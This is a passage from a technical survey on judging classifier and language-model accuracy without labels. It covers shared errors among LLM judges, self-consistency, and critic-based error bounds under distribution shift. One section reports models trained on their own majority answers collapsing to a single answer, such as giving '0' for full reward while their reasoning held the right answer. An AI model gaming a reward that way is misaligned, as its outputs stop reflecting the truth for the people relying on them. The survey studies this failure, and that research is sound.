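Three agreement rates can seldom refute independence, because three unknown accuracies can usually be adjusted to fit them. They refute it only when the solution is impossible, as with some of the NELL estimates. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) points out a subtler sign of dependence. A classifier's accuracy on a finite sample is a ratio of whole numbers, so if the formula returns an irrational number, the errors cannot have been exactly independent in that sample. However, even classifiers with truly independent errors will deviate slightly from independence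 in almost any sample, so this sign cannot distinguish serious dependence from chance.

A fourth classifier makes a real test possible. Under independence, with the symmetric errors of the first example,

c₁₂c₃₄ = c₁₃c₂₄ = c₁₄c₂₃,

because each product contains the factors of all four classifiers once. If the group adds a network with an accuracy of 60% to the original three, all three products are 0.038. With the 10% of pictures that every network gets wrong, they become 0.092, 0.081 and 0.077, and enough unlabelled pictures would reveal the difference. The products would be the same if the networks were all right on those pictures. The test therefore detects that the networks depend on each other, but not whether this makes them better or worse.

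It can also miss dependence entirely. Suppose four networks make independent errors with 80% accuracy on 90% of pictures, and all fail on the other 10%. Every pair still agrees equally often, so the three products stay equal. The formula returns 83%, while the true accuracy is 72%. The dependence shows up only in how often all four agree, which is 47.0% of pictures instead of the 46.5% expected under independence. Measuring such a small difference reliably takes tens of thousands of pictures.

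Dependence within small groups is easier to find. Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers*, assume that classifiers fall into groups, and that each group depends on the truth only through its own hidden variable. Given the truth, these hidden variables are independent of one another. Covariances between groups then follow one product rule, and covariances within groups follow another. For each pair of classifiers i and j, Jaffe and colleagues add up violations of an equality like the one above, r_ij r_kl = r_il r_kj, where r is a covariance, over all choices of two other classifiers k and l. A high total suggests that i and j belong to the same group.

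They applied this to a public competition on detecting cancer mutations in DNA, which supplied predictions from more than 100 classifiers built by different laboratories. High totals, computed without labels, matched the dependence found using the true labels. Combining the classifiers in a way that accounted for the groups gave balanced error rates of 1.6%, 2.3% and 1.8% on three data sets, compared with 1.7%, 2.8% and 2.3% for a method that assumed independence. In simulations with 20 classifiers, the method worked nearly as well as possible when the dependent group had up to six members, but did worse with larger groups. Finding a group requires enough classifiers outside it for comparison. If every classifier had the same teacher, their outputs would fit the independence model perfectly, with the teacher's answer in place of the truth.

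### No statistic separates a right consensus from a wrong one

Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, prove how far this problem extends. They study AI agents that select documents or papers for a human expert to judge. Suppose that the models' outputs reflect the truth only through a shared representation Z, so that once Z is known, the outputs say nothing more about the true label Y. Any rule may combine the outputs of k models into an answer A, which is 0 or 1. It could be a majority vote or simply the answer of one model. Let g(z) be the probability that A = 1 when Z = z, and η(z) the probability that Y = 1 when Z = z. The proof has four steps:

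1. At any given z, A and Y are independent, so the answer is right with probability gη + (1 − g)(1 − η).
2. This is a weighted average of η and 1 − η, so it is at most the larger of the two. The error at z is therefore at least the smaller of the two, and the overall error is at least E[min{η(Z), 1 − η(Z)}], for every rule and every number of models.
3. The distribution of the outputs depends on how often each z occurs and on what the models do there. Since η appears in neither, the outputs look the same whatever η is, and so does g.
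4. With g fixed, the probability of being right at z changes in a straight line from 1 − g when η = 0 to g when η = 1. By choosing η at each z, one can therefore give the rule any accuracy from E[min{g(Z), 1 − g(Z)}] to E[max{g(Z), 1 − g(Z)}].

If Z determines the answer completely, this range runs from 0 to 100%.

For example, let Z be whether an animal looks like a fox or a dog, with both equally common. Each model reports the appearance correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, so any two agree on 82% of pictures. The three-classifier formula gives each model an accuracy of 90%, but its true accuracy at identifying the species depends on how often appearance matches species.

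| Appearance matches species | Accuracy of one model | Majority vote of very many models | Formula's estimate for one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| 95% | 86% | 95% | 90% |
| 60% | 58% | 60% | 90% |
| 0% | 10% | 0% | 90% |

The outputs have the same distribution in every row. Adding models makes the vote a more reliable indicator of appearance without changing how well appearance indicates species. The formula equates appearance with species, so it returns the highest accuracy consistent with the outputs.

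The limit on accuracy in step 2 applies only if the representation stays the same as models are added. A model that also heard the animal could exceed that limit. The problem in steps 3 and 4 is harder to avoid, because if we let Z be the entire input, the theorem covers any models that see nothing else. The result is then the same as in the earlier example with two kinds of input, where the target error could be anything from zero to 100%.

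Dawid and Skene's model can recover the hidden variable that makes the outputs independent, though not which of its values corresponds to which label. Treating that variable as the truth is a separate assumption, and Chang and Zhang point out that it cannot be tested from the outputs. There can still be good reasons for it. For example, observers who examined a patient separately, with different instruments, may have little in common except the patient's condition. But networks trained on the same pictures also share the influence of those pictures' peculiarities, and the hidden variable may reflect these as well as the truth.

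### Methods that model shared errors

Recent work on this problem mostly concerns language models that grade answers and often make errors on the same ones. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) show how much accuracy can be lost by assuming independence when combining the votes of many such judges. In their simplest example, each judge approves half of the good answers and half of the bad ones, so no single vote is informative. But the judges tend to vote alike on good answers and to split on bad ones. A method that assumes independence gains no information from the votes, however many judges there are, and is wrong half the time if half the answers are good. If a rule instead uses how one-sided the vote is, its error approaches zero as judges are added. Balasubramanian et al. prove a similar result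 for judges that individually beat chance.

Their model replaces the independence assumption with a strength of attraction or repulsion between each pair of judges, which may differ between good and bad answers. In the example, the better rule works because it uses the association between one-sided votes and good answers. Unlabelled votes would show that some answers get one-sided votes and others get split votes, but not which group is good.

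Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, consider a single language model that judges the same item several times. If the model gives the same wrong verdict all ten times, a method that assumes independent verdicts will treat that verdict as almost certainly right. They tested seven models in 42 settings, ten times per item, and compared the results with human labels. In all 42 settings, this method underestimated the total error (the rate of wrong acceptances plus the rate of wrong rejections), by a median of 31 points.

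Their alternative gives each item its own probability of acceptance, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1), so a model can be consistently wrong about some items. This reduced the median error to 13 points. The method replaces independence with an assumption about how these probabilities vary between items, and it generally requires at least five verdicts per item. The model must also accept correct items more often than incorrect ones. In the seven settings where it did not, the method ranked items worse than chance. Very strong correlation remains a problem even when the probabilities do follow a beta distribution. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9 between verdicts, ten verdicts per item and a true total error of 25 points, the estimate was about 19 points too low.

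*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) models the causes of shared errors, which it calls confounders. For instance, several judges might prefer long answers and give them high scores whatever their quality. CARE first separates direct links between particular judges from factors that affect many judges. One version, for numerical scores, assumes that the scores and factors are jointly normal, that the factors are independent and of different strengths, and that they affect the judges in clearly different patterns. Another version, for yes-or-no judgments and preferences, looks for three groups of judges that are independent given both the quality and the confounder.

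With 11 to 20 language models as judges, the version of CARE for numerical scores had the lowest error on all six scoring data sets. Its largest improvement over majority voting was 26.8%, though on that data set it was only 8% better than the best alternative. Results on six classification and preference data sets were more mixed. On SHP, a set of human preferences between answers, one version of CARE was right 69.5% of the time and the other 54.3%, while majority voting scored 62.6%. On PKU-SAFER, which asks which of two answers is safer, an older method that assumes independence did slightly better than both versions.

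CARE still has to identify which of the factors it finds is quality. By default, it uses the one that accounts for the most shared variation in the scores, so if length influenced the judges more than quality did, CARE would report length as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated answers to choose the factor when this default may be wrong.

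## Shared errors among language models

Researchers can easily collect many answers to a question from language models. If the models' errors were conditionally independent, Dawid and Skene's argument could justify treating agreement among the answers as a sign that they are right. Researchers can use benchmarks with known answers to measure how far the errors are from independent.

Agreement can be measured across repeated samples from one model, across different wordings of a question, or across different models. A model can give different answers to the same question because it chooses its words partly at random. Repeated sampling shows whether it has a settled answer, though that answer may be wrong. Rewording the question or reordering its options shows whether the answer depends on the phrasing or the order. Asking a different model can expose mistakes that the first makes under every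 wording, but only if the second doesn't make them too.

### Repeated samples from one model

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared the share of a model's samples that gave the most common answer with whether that answer was right. It used 265,000 answers from three sizes of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, which 53 people on a university course had collected by sampling each question 50 times. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The Spearman correlation between agreement and correctness was positive in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, but it was at most 0.59 and as low as 0.20.

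The table shows four of the GPQA settings. "High agreement" means that at least 80% of the samples gave the same answer.

| Model | Average agreement | Majority answer right | Cases with high agreement | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 52% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 79% | 58% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% | 77% | 48% |

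The full GPT-4.1 had the highest self-agreement but was no more accurate than the mini version. Its self-agreement was so often near the maximum that it hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. In a smaller test on 48 GPQA questions, the correlation was 0.74 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.44 for Claude Opus 4.7, although Opus had higher self-agreement. Self-agreement is therefore a useful signal for some models, but we need labelled data to tell which ones.

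Wrong samples could agree because the model favours one wrong answer to the question, or because something else links the samples in a batch. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested the first explanation on Ding's data. They used other batches to estimate how often the model gave each answer to a question, then simulated independent samples with those frequencies. The simulation reproduced 81–93% of the agreement in wrong batches on GPQA and 59–78% on AIME. For five models with publicly available weights, sampled under a different procedure, it reproduced nearly all of the agreement. Most agreement on wrong answers can therefore arise from a stable preference alone, and drawing more samples only gives a more precise estimate of that preference.

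Agreement among repeated samples can still save money by showing when to stop sampling. In Ding's simulation, a rule that stopped once a consensus appeared needed about 20 samples per question instead of 50 and had the same error rate. The rule works because early agreement predicts the remaining samples, which it can do even when the consensus is wrong.

### Reworded questions

Some agreement between samples comes from how a question is presented. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 GPQA questions, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer fell from 50% to 29%, and the content of that answer stayed the same under every order on only 35% of questions. These figures are imprecise with so few questions, but they suggest that the model sometimes chose an option more for its position in the list than for its content.

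Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions from two professional finance qualifications and on calculations from financial tables. They altered each question in up to ten ways, such as reordering the options, paraphrasing, translating or adding irrelevant text, with three versions of each. They scored the consistency of the answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and counted 0.8 or more as high.

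| Consistency | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Lower | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |
| All | 21,156 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

Highly consistent answers made up 90% of all answers but 60% of the wrong ones, so they were wrong much less often than the rest. Accepting only the highly consistent answers would reduce the error rate by a third.

The remaining errors are hard to remove by filtering for consistency. In 78% of the highly consistent wrong cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 reduced consistent wrong answers only from 7.2% to 5.1% of all cases. Filtering by consistency therefore helps to the extent that a model's mistakes depend on wording. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova recommend measuring this on a small labelled sample before relying on the filter in a new field.

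A model that checks its own work can also be consistently wrong. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten models to produce something with a stated property, such as an example of a concept, and then to judge whether it had that property. Models that agreed with themselves more often also reproduced more clinical mistakes from a physician-confirmed set, even after controlling for benchmark performance. Ten models are too few to explain this pattern, but the pattern is a reason not to choose a model for medical work by its self-consistency.

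### Answers from different models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined whether different models make different mistakes. They used models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face and the other by Stanford's HELM project. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two gave the same answer on questions that both got wrong. The chance rate is how often the answers would match if each model picked a wrong option at random.

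| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Chance rate | Pairs above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% | 100% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% | 97.5% |

For questions that two models both got wrong on the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer raised the rate of matching answers by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a basic architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models also gave the same wrong answers more often, even when they had different developers and architectures. On HELM, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

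The chance rate assumes that all wrong options are equally attractive, but models with nothing else in common may choose the same tempting one. Ding made a stricter comparison that allows for each model's habit of favouring certain letters. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 15 questions both missed (67%), compared with the 31% expected from letter habits alone. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of tempting options from that of similar training, and some of the questions may have had wrong answer keys. But both tempting options and similar training can make models agree on wrong answers, so either is a problem for anyone relying on agreement.

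The effect of matching wrong answers depends on how often both models are wrong. Suppose two models are each right on 70% of four-option questions and both are wrong on 20%, so both are right on 60%. If their wrong answers match a third of the time when both are wrong, they agree on 66.7% of questions and are wrong on 10% of those. If their wrong answers match 60% of the time, as on HELM, they agree on 72% of questions and are wrong on 17% of those.

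Better models can share a larger fraction of their errors and still be more trustworthy when they agree. If two models are each right on 95% of questions, both wrong on 3%, and give the same wrong answer on 80% of that 3%, only 2.5% of their agreed answers are wrong. But comparing their answers misses 48% of each model's errors, compared with 40% for the weaker pair.

Shared errors also distort the scores one model gives another. A judge that grades answers by comparing them with its own accepts mistakes it shares and rejects correct answers to questions it gets wrong. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same developer, and underestimated the accuracy of stronger ones. They recommend using labelled data to correct the scores for each pair of judge and model.

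More recent models share errors too. In the financial study, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong on 159 of 4,264 cases, about 3.5 times as many as would be expected if their errors were independent. Some of the excess would be explained by question difficulty, since both models err more on hard questions.

### Errors shared question by question

Two models' multiple-choice answers can only match or differ, but numerical estimates also show the size and direction of each model's error. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.51 million answers from 15 fairly small models to 529 Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate, such as the number of piano tuners in a city. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of 1.

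If one model answers a question N times and we average the answers on this scale, the expected squared error over all questions is

μ² + A + B/N.

Here μ is the model's average error over all questions, A measures how much its average error varies from question to question, and B measures how much its answers vary on the same question. Averaging more answers shrinks only the last term. For the typical model, A made up 90.6% of A + B, so averaging 30 answers reduces A + B/N by only about 9%, and the 30 answers are worth about 1.1 independent ones. In the experiments, the typical error of a team of 30 was a median of 1.7% smaller than that of a single answer. If the answers had been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74–79%.

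Fortuna and Bertalanič subtracted a model's average error on a question and found that the remaining errors of its answers were practically uncorrelated. The answers were in this sense independent, but they were centred on the wrong value, so agreement between them shows only how tightly they cluster around it.

Different models also tended to be wrong in the same direction on the same questions. The correlation between two models' average errors was 0.60–0.69 even after the researchers limited the effect of extreme values and removed the models' shared tendency to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. Letting copies of a model see and revise one another's answers reduced the spread of the answers by 93% but barely changed A, so discussion created agreement without making the answers noticeably more accurate.

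Mixing models helped only when the models were similarly accurate. Teams that combined five such models had 6.6% less error than the average for teams that each used only one of the five. But no mixture did better than the most accurate model, so mixing is most useful to someone who has several similar models and doesn't know which is best.

### Why a different model family helps so little

If models from one family share errors, pairing models from different families seems an obvious remedy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why the gain can be small. They consider two models that each accept or reject a set of claims. Among the false claims, let p₁ and p₂ be the shares that each model accepts, and ρ the correlation between these errors. The share of false claims that both accept is then

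p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is what correlation adds. If the models accept 10% and 5% of false claims, independent errors give an overlap of 0.5%. The overlap can't exceed the second model's error rate of 5%, which it reaches when the first model accepts every false claim that the second does, at a correlation of 0.69. The same two error rates therefore allow a tenfold difference in how many false claims both models accept.

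Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 models from five families on five data sets. They compared the models' written verdicts with probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether a claim is true. With one type of probe, pairing across families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

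The formula explains most of this. In the example with error rates of 10% and 5%, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the overlap from 2.9% to 2.2%. The first term doesn't change, and it made up about half of the overlap in the experiments. Some of the models available only for cross-family pairs were also less accurate, which raised the first term. The overlap ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the effect of family was small by comparison.

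Accuracy made a larger difference. When Gorbett and colleagues adjusted the written verdicts to accept claims as often as the probes did, two written verdicts both accepted a false claim 13.3% of the time, compared with 9.1% for two probes. The first term accounted for nearly all of the improvement, falling from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the correlation term fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%.

### Shared errors that contradictions reveal

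Measuring p₁, p₂ and ρ requires labels, but Gorbett and colleagues found a lower bound on the overlap that doesn't need them. They pair each claim with an opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true. For example, one claim might be "61 is smaller than 72" and its opposite "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both has accepted a false claim, and we can tell this without knowing which one is false. If two models each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false one. The share of pairs on which this happens is therefore a lower bound on the share of false claims that both models accept.

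Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs, and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim, so the lower bound is 6%, while the real figure is 10%. In the other 4 pairs, both models accept "larger" and reject "smaller". These answers are consistent, so without labels they can't be distinguished from correct agreement about another pair of numbers. Raising the bound therefore requires a further assumption about which claims are true.

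The proportion of shared errors that the bound detects depends on how the models err. Written verdicts leaned towards "yes", which produces many contradictions. Once this was corrected for, the bound detected between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in written verdicts, depending on the data set. For probes trained on both claims of each pair, it detected between 5% and 77%. Training a model to answer opposite claims consistently would move the bound towards zero even if the model made as many mistakes as before, so a low bound is not evidence of accuracy. A high bound does prove that there are shared errors, provided that exactly one claim in every pair is true.

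### Training a model on its own majority answers

Some developers use a model's own majority answer as the label and reward the model for matching it. This makes the majority answer more probable, whether it is right or wrong, so the next round of samples agrees more.

Training a model to strengthen its own majority answers can improve its accuracy while making its agreement useless as evidence. Suppose that on 60 of 100 questions, 90% of the model's samples give the majority answer, which is right on 54 of them. On the other 40, half the samples give the majority answer, which is right on 16. If no sample is right where the majority is wrong, a single sample is right 57% of the time on average. If training only strengthens the majority answers until every sample gives them, that figure rises to 70%. Before training, the majority answer was right on 90% of the high-agreement questions and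 40% of the low-agreement ones. After training, agreement is 100% on every question, so it neither separates right answers from wrong ones nor matches the model's accuracy.

Taking more samples from a model doesn't correct the majority vote if the model's most common answer is wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the error of a vote into two parts. A small sample may miss the answer that the model gives most often, and that answer may be wrong. For a question with two possible answers, the probability that the vote misses the model's most common answer is at most exp(−2mγ²), where m is the number of samples and γ is how far the probability of a right answer is from one half. If a model is right 40% of the time on such a question, a vote of 301 samples is wrong more than 99% of the time, compared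 with 60% for a single sample.

Even so, the first results of such training were impressive. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained models on a benchmark's questions without using the correct answers, then tested them on the same questions. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematical model, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the mathematics benchmark AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on another, MATH-500, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA. In some experiments, the trained model also became more accurate than the original model's majority answers, which it could not have done if training had only strengthened those answers.

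Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, found a similar gain and a later collapse. On two sets of mathematics problems, training on majority answers at first worked about as well as training on correct ones. On a third, larger set, accuracy on separate test problems peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, then fell sharply just as agreement jumped. The model had begun to give nearly the same final answer to every problem, which is optimal under the reward because identical answers always match the majority.

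*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model trained in this way on science questions. The model answered "0" when asked how much sugar to dissolve and again when asked for the maximum speed of a wheel. Its written reasoning contained the correct answer each time, but the final "0" earned the full reward because all the samples agreed on it.

Agreement can become uninformative well before such a collapse. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), the share of samples giving the majority answer rose much faster under this training than under training on true labels, without a matching gain in accuracy. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the majority answer is wrong much more often on harder questions, and training then reinforces the mistake.

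*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) compared several ways of rewarding a model for its own agreement or confidence. With all of them, performance rose and then fell, and when it collapsed depended mainly on the model's initial abilities. Training on small, specialised sets of questions avoided the collapse, even when the initial majority answers were all wrong.

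Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, propose an explanation for how training on wrong labels can still improve a model. Each training step combines the changes computed from many questions. If the changes from wrong labels are unrelated, they largely cancel, while those from correct labels reinforce one another. On five models, the average direction of change under majority-vote labels was indistinguishable from that under true labels.

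A shared pattern in the mistakes matters more than their number. Wilson and colleagues measured the similarity of the two directions on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Reversing 20% of the true labels at random left the similarity at about 1. Reversing 20% by a rule based on response length reduced it to 0.29, and reversing 31% by that rule made the training point away from the right direction. Majority labels should therefore work best when a model's mistakes are specific to individual questions, and fail when one misconception causes errors on many questions.

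Training on true labels still gave better results. After 20 steps, one model's majority-vote accuracy on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority labels and to 84.5% with true labels. Wilson and colleagues also found that the mistakes from successive steps accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would, although they followed them for only nine steps. Agreement rises both before and after the harm begins to outweigh the gain, so it cannot be used to detect that point. Shafayat and colleagues therefore suggest testing the model on a small labelled set during training and keeping the version that scores highest.

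## Worst-case bounds and small labelled samples

ATC and ALine can underestimate the target error. An evaluator deciding whether a network is safe to use may prefer an upper bound on the error, even a loose one. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) derive such a bound from unlabelled target data and an assumption about the true labels. A small random sample of labelled target data can replace that assumption.

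### Training a critic to disagree

Two networks from the same training procedure may agree only because they share mistakes, so Rosenfeld and Garg search for disagreement deliberately. They keep the classifier h fixed and train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with h on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs. If a critic c manages both, its labels describe one way in which h could be right on the source and wrong on the target. They measure its success by the disagreement discrepancy:

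Δ(h, c) = disagreement rate on the target − disagreement rate on the source.

If the critic differs from h on 2% of summer pictures and 17% of winter pictures, the discrepancy is 15 percentage points.

To connect this to error, let y* be the true labelling, which gives every input its one correct label. The classifier disagrees with y* exactly where it is wrong, so Δ(h, y*) is the target error minus the source error. Rearranging gives

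target error = source error + Δ(h, y*).

This identity always holds, but nobody can compute its last term without target labels. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore assume that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large:

Δ(h, y*) ≤ Δ(h, c).

Substituting this into the identity gives the bound

target error ≤ source error + Δ(h, c).

The evaluator can estimate both terms on the right from labelled source data and unlabelled target data that the critic did not train on. Hoeffding's inequality supplies a margin for sampling error. With n_S source examples and n_T target inputs, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

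target error ≤ observed source error + observed discrepancy + √((n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2n_S n_T)).

Suppose the observed source error is 8%, the observed discrepancy is 15 points, both samples contain 10,000 pictures and δ is 1%. The margin is √(50,000 × 4.605 / 200,000,000), or 3.4 points, so the target error is at most 26.4% if the assumption holds. Small samples make the bound much looser. Some targets in Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments had only 68 inputs, which makes the margin at least 18 points.

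The critic has to be simple because an unrestricted one could agree with h on every source input and disagree with it on every input that occurs only in the target. This would push the bound towards 100% for almost any shift. Rosenfeld and Garg use linear critics whose inputs are either the network's internal features or only its raw class scores. A more restricted critic gives a tighter bound but is more likely to miss a way h could be wrong.

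### How often the bound held

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image collections, with δ = 1%. The table separates networks trained with domain-adversarial methods from the others. These methods try to make source and target features indistinguishable. A method's limit "holds" if the true error is no higher than the limit, and the gap is the average absolute difference between the two, in percentage points.

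| Method | Holds, other training | Gap, other training | Holds, domain-adversarial | Gap, domain-adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 12.2% | 10.6 | 1.7% | 10.8 |
| ATC | 30.0% | 6.7 | 18.3% | 8.4 |
| Critic using features | 100% | 28.1 | 100% | 19.2 |
| Critic using class scores | 98.9% | 15.0 | 75.0% | 9.4 |
| Critic using class scores, no sampling margin | 75.6% | 8.3 | 41.7% | 6.4 |

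ATC's error estimate was too low in 70% of the ordinary cases. ATC was never meant to give an upper limit, but an estimate that was too high as often as too low would be too low only about half the time. The critic's bound rarely failed in these cases, but it overstated the error by about 15 points on average. Much of its reliability came from the sampling margin, since without it the bound failed in about a quarter of cases.

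Rosenfeld and Garg predicted the failures under domain-adversarial training. A critic with discrepancy Δ can be used to guess which distribution an input came from, by answering "target" wherever the critic disagrees with h and "source" elsewhere. If source and target inputs are equally common, the guess is right with probability (1 + Δ)/2. Training that makes source and target features indistinguishable therefore forces the discrepancy of every critic that uses those features towards zero, regardless of how the error changes.

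Suppose 30% of summer pictures show hares, all of which the network recognises. In winter, hares make up 10% of the pictures and white stoats 20%, while the other 70% are unchanged. If the network's features are the same for white stoats as for hares, every critic receives the same distribution of features in both seasons and has a discrepancy of zero, although the error has risen by 20 points.

As the impossibility result requires, the bound also does not account for any change in the labels that leaves the inputs unchanged, because every critic's discrepancy is then zero.

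### An assumption equivalent to its conclusion

Rosenfeld and Garg remark that their assumption is equivalent to the bound, apart from the sampling terms. The assumption is that the true labelling has no larger a discrepancy than the critic, which by the identity means that the target error is at most the source error plus the critic's discrepancy. The assumption therefore needs support that does not come from the target labels, as calibration does.

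Earlier findings about trained networks independently support the assumption about the critic. A linear classifier on a network's features can often do well on a shifted target if it is trained on target labels, and in those cases the true labelling is close to one a linear critic could express. Since the critic looks for the largest discrepancy any linear classifier can achieve, it should find at least roughly that of the true labelling. This argument also assumes that nobody chose the target to make h fail. It gives a reason for the assumption about the critic and indicates when to distrust it, whereas calibration of ensembles has no accepted explanation. But the features must preserve the distinctions that matter on the new target. They do not in the stoat example, and the evaluator cannot confirm that they do without labels.

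The assumption also has a good record. Rosenfeld and Garg later checked it with target labels, on ordinary shifts with at least 500 target examples. They counted it as confirmed only if the observed target error was so far below the bound that this would happen by chance at most one time in a million. In the example with 10,000 pictures from each season, the observed winter error would have to be 15.6% or less. The test confirmed the assumption for 55.7% of shifts with critics that used features and 25.7% with critics that used class scores. The other cases were undecided, since failing the test does not show that the assumption is false.

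The critic's bound has this record partly because it is a weaker claim. Calibration requires labels to occur at particular frequencies, while the bound requires only that the error stay below a limit, and a limit of 100% would always hold. A fairer comparison adds a safety margin to ATC. For each of their collections, Rosenfeld and Garg used a margin that would have made ATC's figure hold 95% of the time on the others. Averaged over the collections, the figure held 94.4% of the time with a gap of 15.0 points, the same gap as the critic's bound. When they failed, ATC's figure was too low by 8.8 points on average and the critic's by 0.1. The critic's assumption is therefore easier to judge than its rivals and somewhat better supported, but most of its advantage over ATC with a margin concerns ATC's rare, large failures.

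### When training does not find the worst critic

The bound also depends on finding a critic with a nearly maximal discrepancy. Gradient-based training cannot maximise the discrepancy directly, because a small change in the critic's weights usually leaves the number of disagreements unchanged, so researchers optimise a smooth substitute. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that with more than two classes, a critic that optimises the earlier substitutes perfectly can still fall short of the largest discrepancy.

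If one kind of picture makes up 1% of the source and 1.5% of the target, a critic that disagrees with h on these pictures adds 1.5 percentage points to disagreement on the target and 1 point on the source, which raises the discrepancy by half a point. With ten classes, however, the best critic under Rosenfeld and Garg's training objective agrees with h on any picture that is less than 1.8 times as common in the target as in the source. The discrepancy it achieves therefore leaves out this half point, and the bound is too low.

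Marchant and colleagues replace the part of the objective that rewards disagreement with −log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the critic gives to h's predicted class. The new objective found the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of the 130 combinations of shift and network tested. The number of failed bounds for domain-adversarial networks fell from 13 to 6. Their theorem that perfect training on the new objective always maximises the discrepancy holds for two classes, but not in general. In the ten-class example, the objective reaches its optimum when p is 0.4, however the critic divides the remaining 0.6. If the critic spreads that 0.6 evenly over the other nine classes, h's class is still the most probable, so the critic agrees with h.

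Finding larger discrepancies makes the bound safer but less informative. The table gives results from another experiment by Marchant and colleagues using Entity-13, which groups ImageNet objects into 13 broad classes.

| Target | True error | Bound, earlier objective | Bound, new objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version of CIFAR-10 | 9.3% | 19.4% | 28.7% |
| CIFAR-100, altered contrast | 33.0% | 94.2% | 100% |
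| fMoW, 2016–2018 | 47.1% | 74.5% | 95.3% |
| Entity-13, new kinds of object | 46.5% | 48.4% | 44.2% |
| iWildCam | 26.5% | 100% | 100% |

With the new objective, the bound was 100%, and so uninformative, for 7 of the 17 targets, including iWildCam, the one most like the conservation group's pictures. On Entity-13, the bound was wrong. Marchant and colleagues ran each pair of source and target only once and warn against reading much into single rows, but these results do show that both problems can occur.

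They also tested targets chosen to defeat the bound. Changing half of the Entity-13 target images by at most 4 of the 255 brightness levels per pixel raised the true error to 69.7%, while the bound was only 47.0%. The argument for the assumption does not cover such cases, because it relies on nobody having chosen the target to make h fail.

A modest number of labels can give a bound as tight as the critic's. If the group labels 200 random winter pictures and the network gets 30 of them wrong, Hoeffding's inequality limits the winter error to 25.7% with 99% probability. This is slightly lower than the 26.4% in the earlier example, and it requires no assumption about how the true labels differ from the network's predictions.

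### Correcting confidence with a labelled sample

Labels and confidence can also work together. In Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, a model supplies a cheap guess for every item, and a small labelled sample measures how far the guesses are off on average. For accuracy, the guess can be the network's confidence:

estimated accuracy = average confidence on unlabelled data − (average confidence on labelled sample − share of labelled sample that is right).

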